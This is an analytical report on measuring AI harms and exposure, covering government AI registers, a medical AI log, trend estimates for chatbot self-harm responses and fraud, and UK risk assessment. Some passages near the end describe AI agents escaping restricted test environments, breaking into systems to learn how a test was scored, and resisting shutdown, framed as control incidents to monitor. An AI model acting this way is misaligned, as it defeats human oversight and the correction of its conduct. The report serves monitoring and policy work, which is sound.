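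The definition of AI also leaves a gap in disclosure. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, doesn't count analytics that follow fixed rules as AI. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could use machine learning to derive rules from data, keep those rules fixed, and no longer have to disclose the system, even though any bias from the data would remain.

US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites more than 2,000 entries for 2024 and more than 3,000 for 2025. The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security uses are exempt, and auditors have found missing entries and inconsistent categories. The increase could therefore reflect better reporting as well as greater AI use.

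Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a separate record for each tool. This is more informative than one statement for a whole agency, but readers still can't tell whether a missing record means that there is no tool or that nobody filed a record for it.

An entry in these registers can represent a tool that ten officials tried or one that processes a million claims. Registers help identify which agencies to question, but governments would need to add the number of decisions or people each tool affects before anyone could calculate a rate of harm.

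### Looking for AI in official documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan tested a way to study governments that disclose little. They collected 3,068 public documents, including regulators' announcements, military commentary and science news, from four American and six Chinese sources. The documents dated from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and from 2024 to April 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate what fraction of each document AI had written.

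Scores were close to zero in 2021. By 2026 the average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the American ones (0.01 to 0.11). An average of 0.07 could mean that AI wrote 7 per cent of every document, or all of one document in 14. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant increase. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, had one of the highest scores among the Chinese sources, at 0.13.

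The detector passed a rough test for false alarms on the 2021 documents. That test doesn't measure how much AI-written text the detector misses, especially after editing or paraphrasing. Independent evidence on its accuracy in Chinese is limited, so the difference between the two countries means little. Pangram also helped to fund the study.

Some samples were very small. The White House science office's documents showed no sign of AI, but there were only five of them in 2026. *Military Review*, the highest-scoring American source, publishes essays by officers and researchers, so its score is weak evidence about how the government itself works.

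Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the test monthly on a fixed set of sources and investigating any change. That seems about right. The test can indicate that an office has begun writing with AI, but an official who used AI to choose a military target or reject a visa might leave no trace of it in a published document.

### A log for medical AI

Hospitals could record each use of AI and what happened to the patient afterwards. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard format, MedLog, in which every call to a model creates a record with nine fields. Suppose an AI system recommends a dose of a blood thinner and the patient later bleeds:

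| Field | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Header | Event number, time and version of the log format |
| Model | Name and version of the dosing system |
| User | The doctor, and the software that called the model |
| Target | The patient's identifier |
| Inputs | Weight, kidney function and current medicines |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | The model's confidence and the guidelines it retrieved |
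| Outputs | The recommended dose |
| Outcomes | The dose given, and the bleeding two days later |
| Feedback | The doctor's comment that the dose looked high |

The software opens the record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes. Later messages have the same event number and add the output, the outcome and any feedback. The hospital can link the bleeding to the recommendation through a doctor's statement, the timing, an automatic search of patient records or a statistical comparison designed to imitate a clinical trial. The hospital can note how strong the link is.

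Noori and colleagues tested the format in four places:

| Place | Use of AI | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warnings of organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warnings of worsening tetanus | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Reports on the quality of sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predictions of missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In Bern, the log showed a fault that doctors couldn't see at the bedside. Among patients who would suffer circulatory failure within eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last blood test became older. The model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign of health, so a low score that reflected only old data could have reassured a doctor.

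The Bern records also show how hard it is to establish cause. After an alarm, 74 per cent of patients had a blood test within four hours, while 60 per cent did at comparable times without one. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have noticed on their own that the patients were getting worse.

To measure exposure to AI, a health ministry would need to count patients or clinical decisions rather than records, because systems create records in different ways. The system in Bern created one every five minutes for each patient, while the one in San Diego sent the same question to the model several times. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the predicted risk exceeded 50 per cent, so a ministry couldn't tell from those records alone how often the model missed a deterioration.

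Logging every use also takes storage and creates sensitive records. Hospitals can store references to patient data instead of copies, and keep only a sample of routine cases. If a hospital kept every alarm but only one in 100 routine predictions, analysts would have to count each routine record 100 times to get the right rate. Combining hospitals' data would require software companies to agree on a common way to connect their systems. MedLog is a promising design for a national measure, but so far it has been tried only in pilots.

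### Donated chat histories

Users of many chatbots can download their conversations and give them to researchers, a practice known as data donation. Each donor's history can cover several companies' products. Researchers can also ask donors what they did with the chatbots' advice, which developers seldom learn.

The main error in donated chat histories arises because people may refuse to take part, or may delete the conversations about illness, sex or crime that a risk analyst most needs to see. The histories can also contain private facts about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to share them.

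Donations are also too few to measure rare harms. If 1,000 people each donated 500 conversations, and one conversation in 100,000 led to harm, researchers would expect to find five cases. They could learn more about common behaviour, such as how often people ask a second chatbot to check the first one's medical advice. Researchers usually collect donations for a single study, so there is no regular national figure.

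### Matching measures to risks

| Risk question | Most useful measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Do more businesses depend on AI? | Business survey, weighted by employment | How heavily each firm uses it |
| Do more people seek medical or emotional advice from chatbots? | Household survey, with donated histories for detail | Children, and people who hide their use |
| Is a medical model becoming less safe? | Log linked to patients' outcomes | Hospitals that keep no log |
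| Which public bodies use AI in decisions about citizens? | Register | Number of decisions, exempt agencies |
| Has a secretive government office begun writing with AI? | Text detection | Use that leaves no published text |

Several serious risks have no usable measure of exposure. Criminals are not going to report in a survey how many voices they have cloned, and nobody can log what they do with a downloaded model. Existing surveys measure only whether people or firms use AI, not how many consequential actions AI agents take.

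Exposure to automated decisions is also unmeasured, though this gap would be easier to close. People who apply for a loan or a job often don't know that an AI system scored them, so a household survey can't count them. The lender or employer knows, and a regulator could require it to report how many applications each system scored and how many it rejected.

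## Estimating whether a harm is growing faster than AI use

Many serious harms have no official count and no good measure of exposure, yet governments still have to judge whether they are rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that uses whatever public data exist. An analyst writes a precise question, estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and compares how fast each has grown. If the data are too weak, the analyst gives no answer. The process takes an hour or two per question.

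### Writing the question

Each question has four parts, the Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe (SORT), and takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Mengesha and colleagues adapted the idea from a format that doctors use to frame clinical questions. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm:

| Part | Meaning | Chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
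| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The periods to compare | Calendar years 2024 and 2025 |

An analyst could instead make people the subject and count how many teenage chatbot users harmed themselves. That question would need different data and might have a different answer. The format shows readers which version the analyst chose, but it doesn't determine which is best.

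A narrower question is more useful but harder to answer. If the question is about suicide deaths among teenagers, an incident database will contain few full matches and many partial ones, such as suicides by adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst should broaden the question. The timeframe matters too, because comparing two annual totals would hide a surge that began in spring and ended by autumn.

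### Four tiers of evidence

The analyst then looks for the best available evidence on harm and, separately, on exposure.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source measures the quantity directly | Crashes that self-driving car companies must report to the US government |
| 2 | The analyst combines several partial sources | Chatbot conversations about self-harm |
| 3 | Experts give a plausible range | Recommended for AI-enabled cyberattacks, but not carried out |
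| 4 | The analyst abstains | Wrongful arrests after a false facial-recognition match |

Analysts should abstain from giving an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree. For wrongful arrests, campaigners had documented only a couple of cases a year, while seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches in total. The true number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between these figures. Analysts should be only as confident in the overall result as they are in the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

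Incident databases give a minimum estimate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a script that uses a language model to check whether each entry's subject and risk event match the question, and to estimate how many harms the entry covers. If either period being compared has fewer than three full matches, the script does not report a trend.

The model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. On chatbot incidents, the average kappa was 0.81 between the model and a human and 0.68 between two humans. The test used only three or four raters per topic and a single run of one model. The script is much less useful for counting victims. Its estimate of the number of people harmed in AIID's 2025 entries on deepfake investment scams ranged from 23 to 970,166.

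### Four trajectories

Dividing harm by exposure in each of the two periods gives two rates. The analyst checks whether the rate and exposure each rose or fell, then finds the matching label among the four in the table. The column on total harm follows because total harm is the rate multiplied by exposure.

| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Total harm | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
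| Escalating | Rises | Rises or stays flat | Rises | Investigate urgently and perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Falls or stays flat | Rises | May rise or fall | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rises or stays flat | Falls | May rise or fall | Protect the smaller group still exposed |
| Receding | Falls | Falls or stays flat | Falls | Continue what seems to work |

"Mitigating" is the easiest label to misread, because the number of victims can rise even as the rate of harm falls. Mengesha and colleagues say the pattern suggests that safeguards are working, but comparing two trends can't show why the rate fell. For example, new users might be less vulnerable than early ones.

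The labels describe only the direction of change, so a receding harm may still affect far more people than an escalating one. The six phases that Abraham and colleagues use also describe how common a harm is.

### How the simulation handles uncertainty

When a trend is weak, a small error in one estimate can move a harm from one label to another. Mengesha and colleagues therefore run a simulation that divides 100 per cent among the four trajectories and a fifth option, Unclassifiable. It has five steps:

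1. The analyst gives a best estimate and an uncertainty factor, $u$, for each of four quantities: harm and exposure in each period. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means that the analyst is 95 per cent confident the true value lies between 2 million and 8 million.
2. A computer draws a random value for each quantity, $X$, around its best estimate, $\bar{X}$. Here $Z$ is a random number from the standard bell curve:

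$$X = \bar{X}\,e^{\sigma Z}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln u}{1.96}$$

3. The computer calculates the change in exposure and the change in harm per exposure:

$$\Delta E = \ln\frac{E_2}{E_1}, \qquad \Delta \hat{H} = \ln\frac{H_2/E_2}{H_1/E_1}$$

4. If either change is smaller than about 5 per cent, the draw counts as unclassifiable. Otherwise it goes to one of the four trajectories.
5. After many draws, the computer reduces the trajectories' weights if the draws disagree about direction. If a rate fell in 90 per cent of draws and rose in 10 per cent, its directional confidence is 80 per cent. The computer multiplies the figures for exposure and harm per exposure, shares that total among the trajectories and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable.

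The computer also discards any draw in which harm is below the minimum from an incident database.

Step 4 conflicts with the table of trajectories. The table labels a harm that rises while exposure stays flat as Escalating, but the simulation labels it Unclassifiable. For example, if telephone fraud increased tenfold while the number of people with telephones stayed the same, the simulation would put almost all the weight on Unclassifiable, even though the danger to each person had grown. An official should therefore check why a harm received that label before setting it aside.

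### The chatbot self-harm case

AIID could not support a trend for this question. The script found two full matches in 2024, one fewer than its minimum of three, and 12 in 2025. Both 2024 cases were individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three general stories. The script estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of which must come from the general stories. One of those stories was about OpenAI's statement on its users, so the total is hardly an independent check on an estimate built from OpenAI's figures.

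Mengesha and colleagues built that estimate as follows:

| Input or result | 2024 | 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of ChatGPT's users | 18% | 18% | Outside estimate |
| Share of weekly users who discuss suicide | 0.15% | 0.15% | OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 |
| Relevant conversations on all chatbots | 4 million | 12 million | User numbers, with ChatGPT's rate applied to its rivals |
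| Conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Assumed failure rates of 60% for the older GPT-4o and 8% for the newest GPT-5 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | Conversations × failure rate |

Exposure tripled, while harmful responses grew by a factor of about 1.7. The rate therefore changed by a factor of

$$\frac{4 / 2.4}{12 / 4} = \frac{1.67}{3} \approx 0.56$$

which is a fall of 44 per cent, from 60 to 33 harmful responses per 100 conversations. Mengesha and colleagues print this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but their answer of 0.55 is about right.

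Total harm still rose by two-thirds despite the lower rate, so a health ministry planning crisis services would need to prepare for the extra 1.6 million harmful responses.

The simulation gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to Mitigating, 31.6 per cent to Unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent to Escalating. Uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure reproduce these weights to within about half a percentage point. With those factors, harm per conversation falls in about 82 per cent of draws, rises in 14 per cent and stays flat in 4 per cent. Subtracting 14 from 82 leaves 68 per cent to share between Mitigating and Escalating, and the other 32 per cent becomes Unclassifiable. The published 31.6 per cent is therefore mostly a penalty for disagreement among the draws, not the probability that nothing changed.

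### Testing the result

The 0.15 per cent figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and is the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI describes it as an initial estimate that may change materially. The question also covers people who seek support over self-harm or less definite thoughts of suicide. Converting the share of users into a number of conversations requires a guess about how often each person raises the subject. At one conversation a week, the estimates correspond to about 51 million American chatbot users a week in 2024 and 154 million in 2025, though the 2025 number looks high but not absurd.

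Applying the same 0.15 per cent share to both years doesn't affect the rate, because the share multiplies both conversations and harmful responses and so cancels out, but it does affect the totals. Suppose the true share in 2024 was 0.30 per cent, perhaps because early users were more isolated. There would then have been 8 million conversations and 4.8 million harmful responses that year, and harmful responses would have fallen to 4 million in 2025. Total harm rose only if the 2024 share was below about 0.25 per cent, and OpenAI published no figure for that year.

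The fall in the rate depends entirely on the assumed failure rates. The assumed drop from 60 to 8 per cent means that the newest GPT-5 failed 87 per cent less often than GPT-4o. When clinicians compared those two models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found only 52 per cent fewer undesired answers. OpenAI's other comparisons are between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. In ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65 per cent. Scores for suicidal intent in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* rose from 0.874 to 0.933, which implies 47 per cent fewer failures.

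One outside test pointed in the opposite direction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave both models the same 120 prompts. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52 (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*), a difference that could well be due to chance. The prompts also covered eating disorders and substance abuse (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). The group probably tested the August version, because Booth's article appeared 12 days before OpenAI announced its improvements.

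Suppose the newer model handled half of the 2025 conversations. The published failure rates then give an average of 34 per cent for the year, very close to the estimate of 33. To show how much the choice of failure rates matters, the next table changes only those rates and keeps the same split, numbers of conversations and uncertainty factors (2 and 1.5).

| Source of the failure rates | Harm per conversation | Harmful responses | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
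|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | 60% → 33% | 2.4m → 4.0m | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| 60% for GPT-4o, with the clinicians' 52% reduction | 60% → 44% | 2.4m → 5.3m | 28% | 60% | 11% |
| The campaign group's test | 43% → 48% | 1.7m → 5.8m | 6% | 86% | 8% |

With the clinicians' figure, the rate still falls, but the most likely result changes from Mitigating to Unclassifiable. With the campaign group's figures, the rate rises slightly, but far too little for the simulation to give a definite classification. Total harm rises in all three rows.

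Other chatbots may not have improved as quickly as ChatGPT. If a quarter of the 2025 conversations were with services that still failed 60 per cent of the time, the overall failure rate would be 40 per cent instead of 33.

The absolute numbers are even less reliable than the trend. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If the true failure rates were a tenth of those assumed, there would have been 240,000 harmful responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the trend would be the same. But the trend holds only if the rates are off by the same factor in both years, and OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It has also changed its safeguards again since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes new measures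 for self-harm conversations, so an analyst shouldn't apply the 2025 failure rates to 2026.

Harm here means a poor response, not an injury. A chatbot might respond poorly to someone who was never in danger, or respond well to someone who dies anyway. Response quality is also partly a matter of opinion, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. Incident databases also blur the distinction between poor responses and injuries. The OECD entry *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) concerns a research test of the chatbot, but AIM's software labelled it an incident and cited a separate lawsuit over a suicide as an example of the possible harm.

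The choice of sources can also change the label. In another version of the case, Mengesha and colleagues took the minimum for harm from AIM, based exposure on two surveys, and classified the case as Escalating. Overall, the evidence supports a rise in conversations about self-harm and probably in poor responses, but it only weakly supports the claim that the rate fell by nearly half.

Better data on harm make a large difference to the weights. US regulators received 537 reports of relevant self-driving car crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell by 42 per cent, almost the same as the fall in the chatbot case, but the weight on Mitigating was 91 per cent because the crash counts needed an uncertainty factor of only 1.1. The result is still sensitive to the mileage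 estimates. Mengesha and colleagues' alternative calculation puts the miles at 78 million in 2024 and 156 million in 2025, which would reduce the fall to about 5 per cent.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

Criminals hide their successful and failed attempts, so harm and exposure are both hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial organisations were causing more data breaches. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025 but declined to draw a conclusion.

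The main source was Verizon's annual report on data breaches. It listed 927 breaches in the financial sector in the earlier year and 1,300 in the later one, a rise of 40 per cent. Among organisations with at least 1,000 employees, however, breaches fell from 117 to 50. The fall may mean little, because Verizon's contributors change from year to year and the victim's size was unknown in most cases. AIID had one full match in the earlier year and two in the later one, too few to be useful.

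None of these sources separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Mengesha and colleagues count any use of AI by the attacker, and assume that practically every sophisticated attack on the sector now involves some. That may well be true, but it means they are in effect counting cyberattacks in general. The number could rise because more people took up cybercrime, even if AI gave them no advantage.

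Exposure was even harder to estimate, because the opportunity for harm is the number of attempted attacks, including those that nobody noticed. The analysts estimated that there are 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, but they could not estimate how often each was attacked. They suggest that government authorities may be able to, because banks already report breaches to them.

Data on investment fraud are better. Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and investment fraud was the largest source of reported losses in 2025 (IC3, 2026). Between 2024 and 2025, complaints about it rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. However, it is difficult to work out how many of these scams used deepfakes.

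IC3 counted AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, across all types of fraud. About 4,400 of them concerned investments, with losses of $632 million. These figures show no trend because there are no matching ones for 2024. They also omit victims who never realised that a video was fake, so SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million in total losses a floor.

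Mengesha and colleagues also considered a much broader measure, the 2025 complaints that involved "pig butchering", in which a scammer wins the victim's trust before proposing a cryptocurrency investment. There were about 62,000 of these, and they say the FBI associates such scams with AI-generated media. An analyst could therefore count either 4,400 or 62,000 complaints as involving AI, a fourteenfold difference.

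Older surveys suggest that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, so the true number of victims could be about 20 times the number of complaints. Publicity about deepfakes might encourage more victims to come forward, which would make the trend look worse than it is.

The number of deepfake solicitations is unknown. Cybersecurity organisations report steep increases, including a 1,300 per cent rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres in one year, but these figures concern other targets. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would make the harm Mitigating. They still leave it Unclassifiable, which is the right decision when they can only guess whether the rate is rising or falling.

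In another version of this case, the analysts measured exposure by the number of American adults with internet or telephone access. That number barely changes, so harm per exposure rose along with harm, and they labelled the scams Escalating. The same kind of fraud received two labels because the analysts changed the denominator.

They classified voice-clone fraud as Escalating, but this result has the same weakness. They found 11 matching AIID entries for 2022–2023 and 101 for 2024–2025. For exposure, they used the roughly 257 million American adults whom a scammer could reach by telephone, a number that hardly changes.

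Harm from cloned-voice scam calls can be measured per telephone owner or per call, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that scammers make 1 million such calls in one year and 20 million in the next, and that the number of victims rises from 10,000 to 100,000. Harm per telephone owner rises tenfold, while harm per call halves, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Both rates are correct, but the first measures the danger to the population and the second measures how well people resist the scam. A government that tracks only harm per telephone owner can't tell whether criminals are making more calls or becoming more convincing, and those problems need different remedies.

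The evidence of harm is also weaker than a ninefold rise in entries suggests. Reported losses from all impostor scams grew by only 9 per cent between 2023 and 2024. IC3 attributed about $5 million in losses in 2025 to calls in which a scammer clones a distressed relative's voice. Part of the rise in entries could be due to press interest or to AIID's editors searching for this kind of case.

### What practitioners said

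Mengesha and colleagues held 42 consultations between January and April 2026, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had also taken part in the consultations. Nineteen of those surveyed worked in industry, 14 in research and 11 in policy or civil society. About 90 per cent said the project's aims were needed or greatly needed, and 80 per cent said they would apply the methods themselves. Around 95 per cent said they would use other people's results if they trusted the methodology.

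These were AI risk and safety professionals, and many had already discussed the project with its creators, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. It shows that there is demand for trend estimates, but not that the estimates are accurate.

Mengesha and colleagues write that respondents found it hardest to know which risks were increasing or decreasing, but this finding needs checking. On their printed scale, where 1 means very hard and 5 very easy, 23 people rated this task 4 or 5 and only 13 rated it 1 or 2. Either the labels are reversed, or most respondents with an opinion found the task easy.

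## Indicators in national risk assessments

Governments use national risk assessments to compare how much attention different risks deserve, including floods, pandemics and terrorism. Knowing that an AI harm is growing isn't enough to make that comparison. The UK is a useful example because it explains its method publicly. Its main assessment is classified, but the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version.

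### How the UK scores a risk

Each risk has an owner, usually the government department responsible for the subject. The owner writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a new pandemic, half the population falls ill.

The owner then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because attackers change their methods quickly. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these scales:

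| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The impact score combines seven kinds of damage, including deaths and injuries, economic losses and the disruption of essential services.

Every score also has a confidence rating. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) bases this rating on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The register shows the uncertainty as lines around each risk's position on a chart, and these lines can be long. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives a digital outage a likelihood range of 1 per cent to more than 25 per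 cent, which covers three of the five scores.

Eight standing panels of outside experts challenge the owners' work. The UK government (2025) said in its Resilience Action Plan that it updates the classified assessment several times a year and reassesses a risk as often as new evidence requires. It is also reviewing the method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for one risk. The changes will take effect from 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

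An AI agent that acts outside its instructions would be hard to classify in this system. It may behave like an attacker although nobody intended an attack, so an official could reasonably use either the two-year period for malicious risks or the five-year period for accidents. If the worst case has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance is about 4 per cent over two years and 10 per cent over five, so the same danger scores 3 as a malicious risk and 4 as an accident. The method for malicious risks also weighs the attacker's intent, which is hard to define for an agent that broke into a company's systems to learn how a test was scored.

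### How governments treat AI

The UK mostly handles AI outside this scoring system. It classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous problem, like climate change, that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks without scoring their likelihood or impact. Officials considered probabilistic methods less effective for systemic, long-lasting problems. They relied on published literature, scrutiny by academics and other departments, and workshops about possible futures.

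The chapter on AI discusses bias, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and job losses. It gives a figure for one trend, the computing power used to train models, which it says doubles every three to four months. It has no figures for AI incidents or for how many people in Britain use AI, and it doesn't discuss AI systems that escape human control. The minister Jarvis (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) covers that danger in a separate AI risk register.

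Owners of acute risks, such as cyberattacks, must also explain how AI makes their risk worse. This is sensible, since a hospital that loses its computers needs the same help whether or not the attacker used AI. But if AI made cyberattacks more likely, their score would rise and readers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

Other countries' assessments are less developed. The Irish government's *National Risk Assessment 2024* lists AI among its technological risks. The OECD's *Country case study Ireland* explains that Ireland has two separate processes called the National Risk Assessment. Australia has no national risk assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*.

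US agencies assessed AI risks in the sectors they oversee. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that none of these assessments measured both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do. The agencies therefore had no risk levels to match with countermeasures.

### What indicators add to scenarios

Scenarios help officials prepare for events that have never happened. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office developed in 2023. There are now five scenarios, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off, and the office hopes all departments will use them as a shared baseline, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

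To tell whether a scenario is coming true, officials need to repeatedly measure quantities that would differ between scenarios, such as the number of tasks businesses give to AI agents. These indicators also give experts a reason to change a score. Without them, a likelihood score could rise from 3 to 4 merely because new people joined the panel.

Risk analysts use "hazard" to mean a source of harm, but in the OECD's incident definitions it means an event that could have led to harm.

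| Measure | What it describes | Example for AI agents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could cause harm | Share of safety tests in which an agent breaks out of its restricted environment | Leading |
| Exposure | How much opportunity there is for harm | Tasks that organisations give to agents each month | Leading |
| Harm | What has gone wrong | Money, data or hours of service lost | Lagging |
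| Capacity to cope | How well society can limit the damage | Share of hospitals that could switch off an agent and restore their records within a day | Leading |

Leading indicators change before harm occurs, and lagging indicators change afterwards. The same measure can be both. For example, a count of AI agents that escaped from tests is a lagging indicator of escapes but may be a leading indicator of a disaster. Intelligence analysts call the search for such early signs "indications and warning", a term that *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies to AI.

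An indicator should be called leading only if it has risen before harm in the past, and AI's history is too short to establish this for most of the examples above. A government needs both leading and lagging indicators, because lagging indicators are easier to trust but arrive too late to prevent the harm they measure.

### Measures that already exist

The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that there was no common method for measuring a country's overall resilience, and promised to develop a baseline from household, local and national indicators. It pointed to a Dutch example from the research organisation RAND, in which experts judge how well a country can prepare for a shock, absorb it, recover and adapt. The government also planned a 2026 pilot of an index of how well critical infrastructure could withstand cyberattacks.

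Some regular figures are already public. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) comes with tables comparing its results with the previous year's, but it covers emergencies in general. The nearest equivalent for AI is the monthly count from the government-funded Loss of Control Observatory, which has no matching measure of how much people use agents.

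Researchers would like to monitor much more. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write a set of research priorities after a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They made society's resilience a research area in its own right, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Their plans for monitoring the wider AI ecosystem include:

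- detecting groups of deployed agents that take part in coordinated misuse
- tracing harmful models that circulate after somebody has released them
- identifying agents so that investigators can attribute their actions
- noticing users who may be vulnerable while they talk to a chatbot

These are research goals, and most would need new tools before a statistical office could publish a number. Monitoring vulnerable users would also require analysing private conversations.

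### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for measuring how well a country could cope with AI. One author works at the UK AI Security Institute, and two contributed while at GitHub and Microsoft. The paper argues that tests of a model can't show how much damage it would do, because the damage also depends on the society that uses it.

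The framework has three components. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over years. Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators for two kinds of threat:

| Component | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
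| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health and density; presence of extremist groups; availability of weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking; supply of security specialists; speed of software repairs | Emergency health plans; trained responders; stocks of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; protection of infrastructure | Screening of synthetic DNA orders; long-term health planning |

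General indicators, such as national income and the impartiality of public services, apply to both.

Some of the suggested measures are rough. For example, the number of GitHub users in a country could stand in for its supply of security specialists, but a web designer with a GitHub account may know nothing about stopping an attack. Gandhi and colleagues call their selection indicative and say that future work should justify each choice.

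They tried the framework on Australia using public data, and nobody else appears to have published an application. The trial suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, and its government cybersecurity. They gave no overall score because, without a target or comparable figures for other countries, they couldn't say whether Australia's capacity was adequate. Much of the data came from international rankings, in which a country can rise merely because others have got worse.

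The framework doesn't yet cover loss of control over AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but found the necessary definitions underdeveloped. They also say that choosing which risks to include requires data on incidents and AI use, so capacity indicators can't replace that data.

### An indicator sheet for AI agents

The sheet below illustrates how a government might track AI agents that act outside their instructions. No government has adopted it, and the trigger levels are invented. It uses the US agencies' definition of a control incident.

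| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Are AI agents causing more control incidents in the UK than a year ago? |
| Numerator | Confirmed control incidents that affected a person, organisation or system in the UK, by month of occurrence |
| Denominator | Tasks that people and organisations in the UK gave to agents in the same month. **Missing** |
| Sources | Developers' reports, affected organisations, the Loss of Control Observatory |
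| Latest reading | UK count unknown; rate unknown. The observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, but this is not a UK figure |
| Companion measure | Near misses, with the safeguard that stopped each one |
| Update interval | Monthly; within 24 hours for a severe incident |
| Confidence | Low for the count; no estimate for the rate |
| Responsible body | DSIT, with analysis by the AI Security Institute |
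| Level that triggers a review | 30 incidents in a month, if the normal number is 20 |
| Level that triggers an emergency response | One incident in which an agent disrupts an essential service or resists shutdown |
| Rule for missing data | After six months without a denominator, DSIT asks developers for task counts and publishes their replies |

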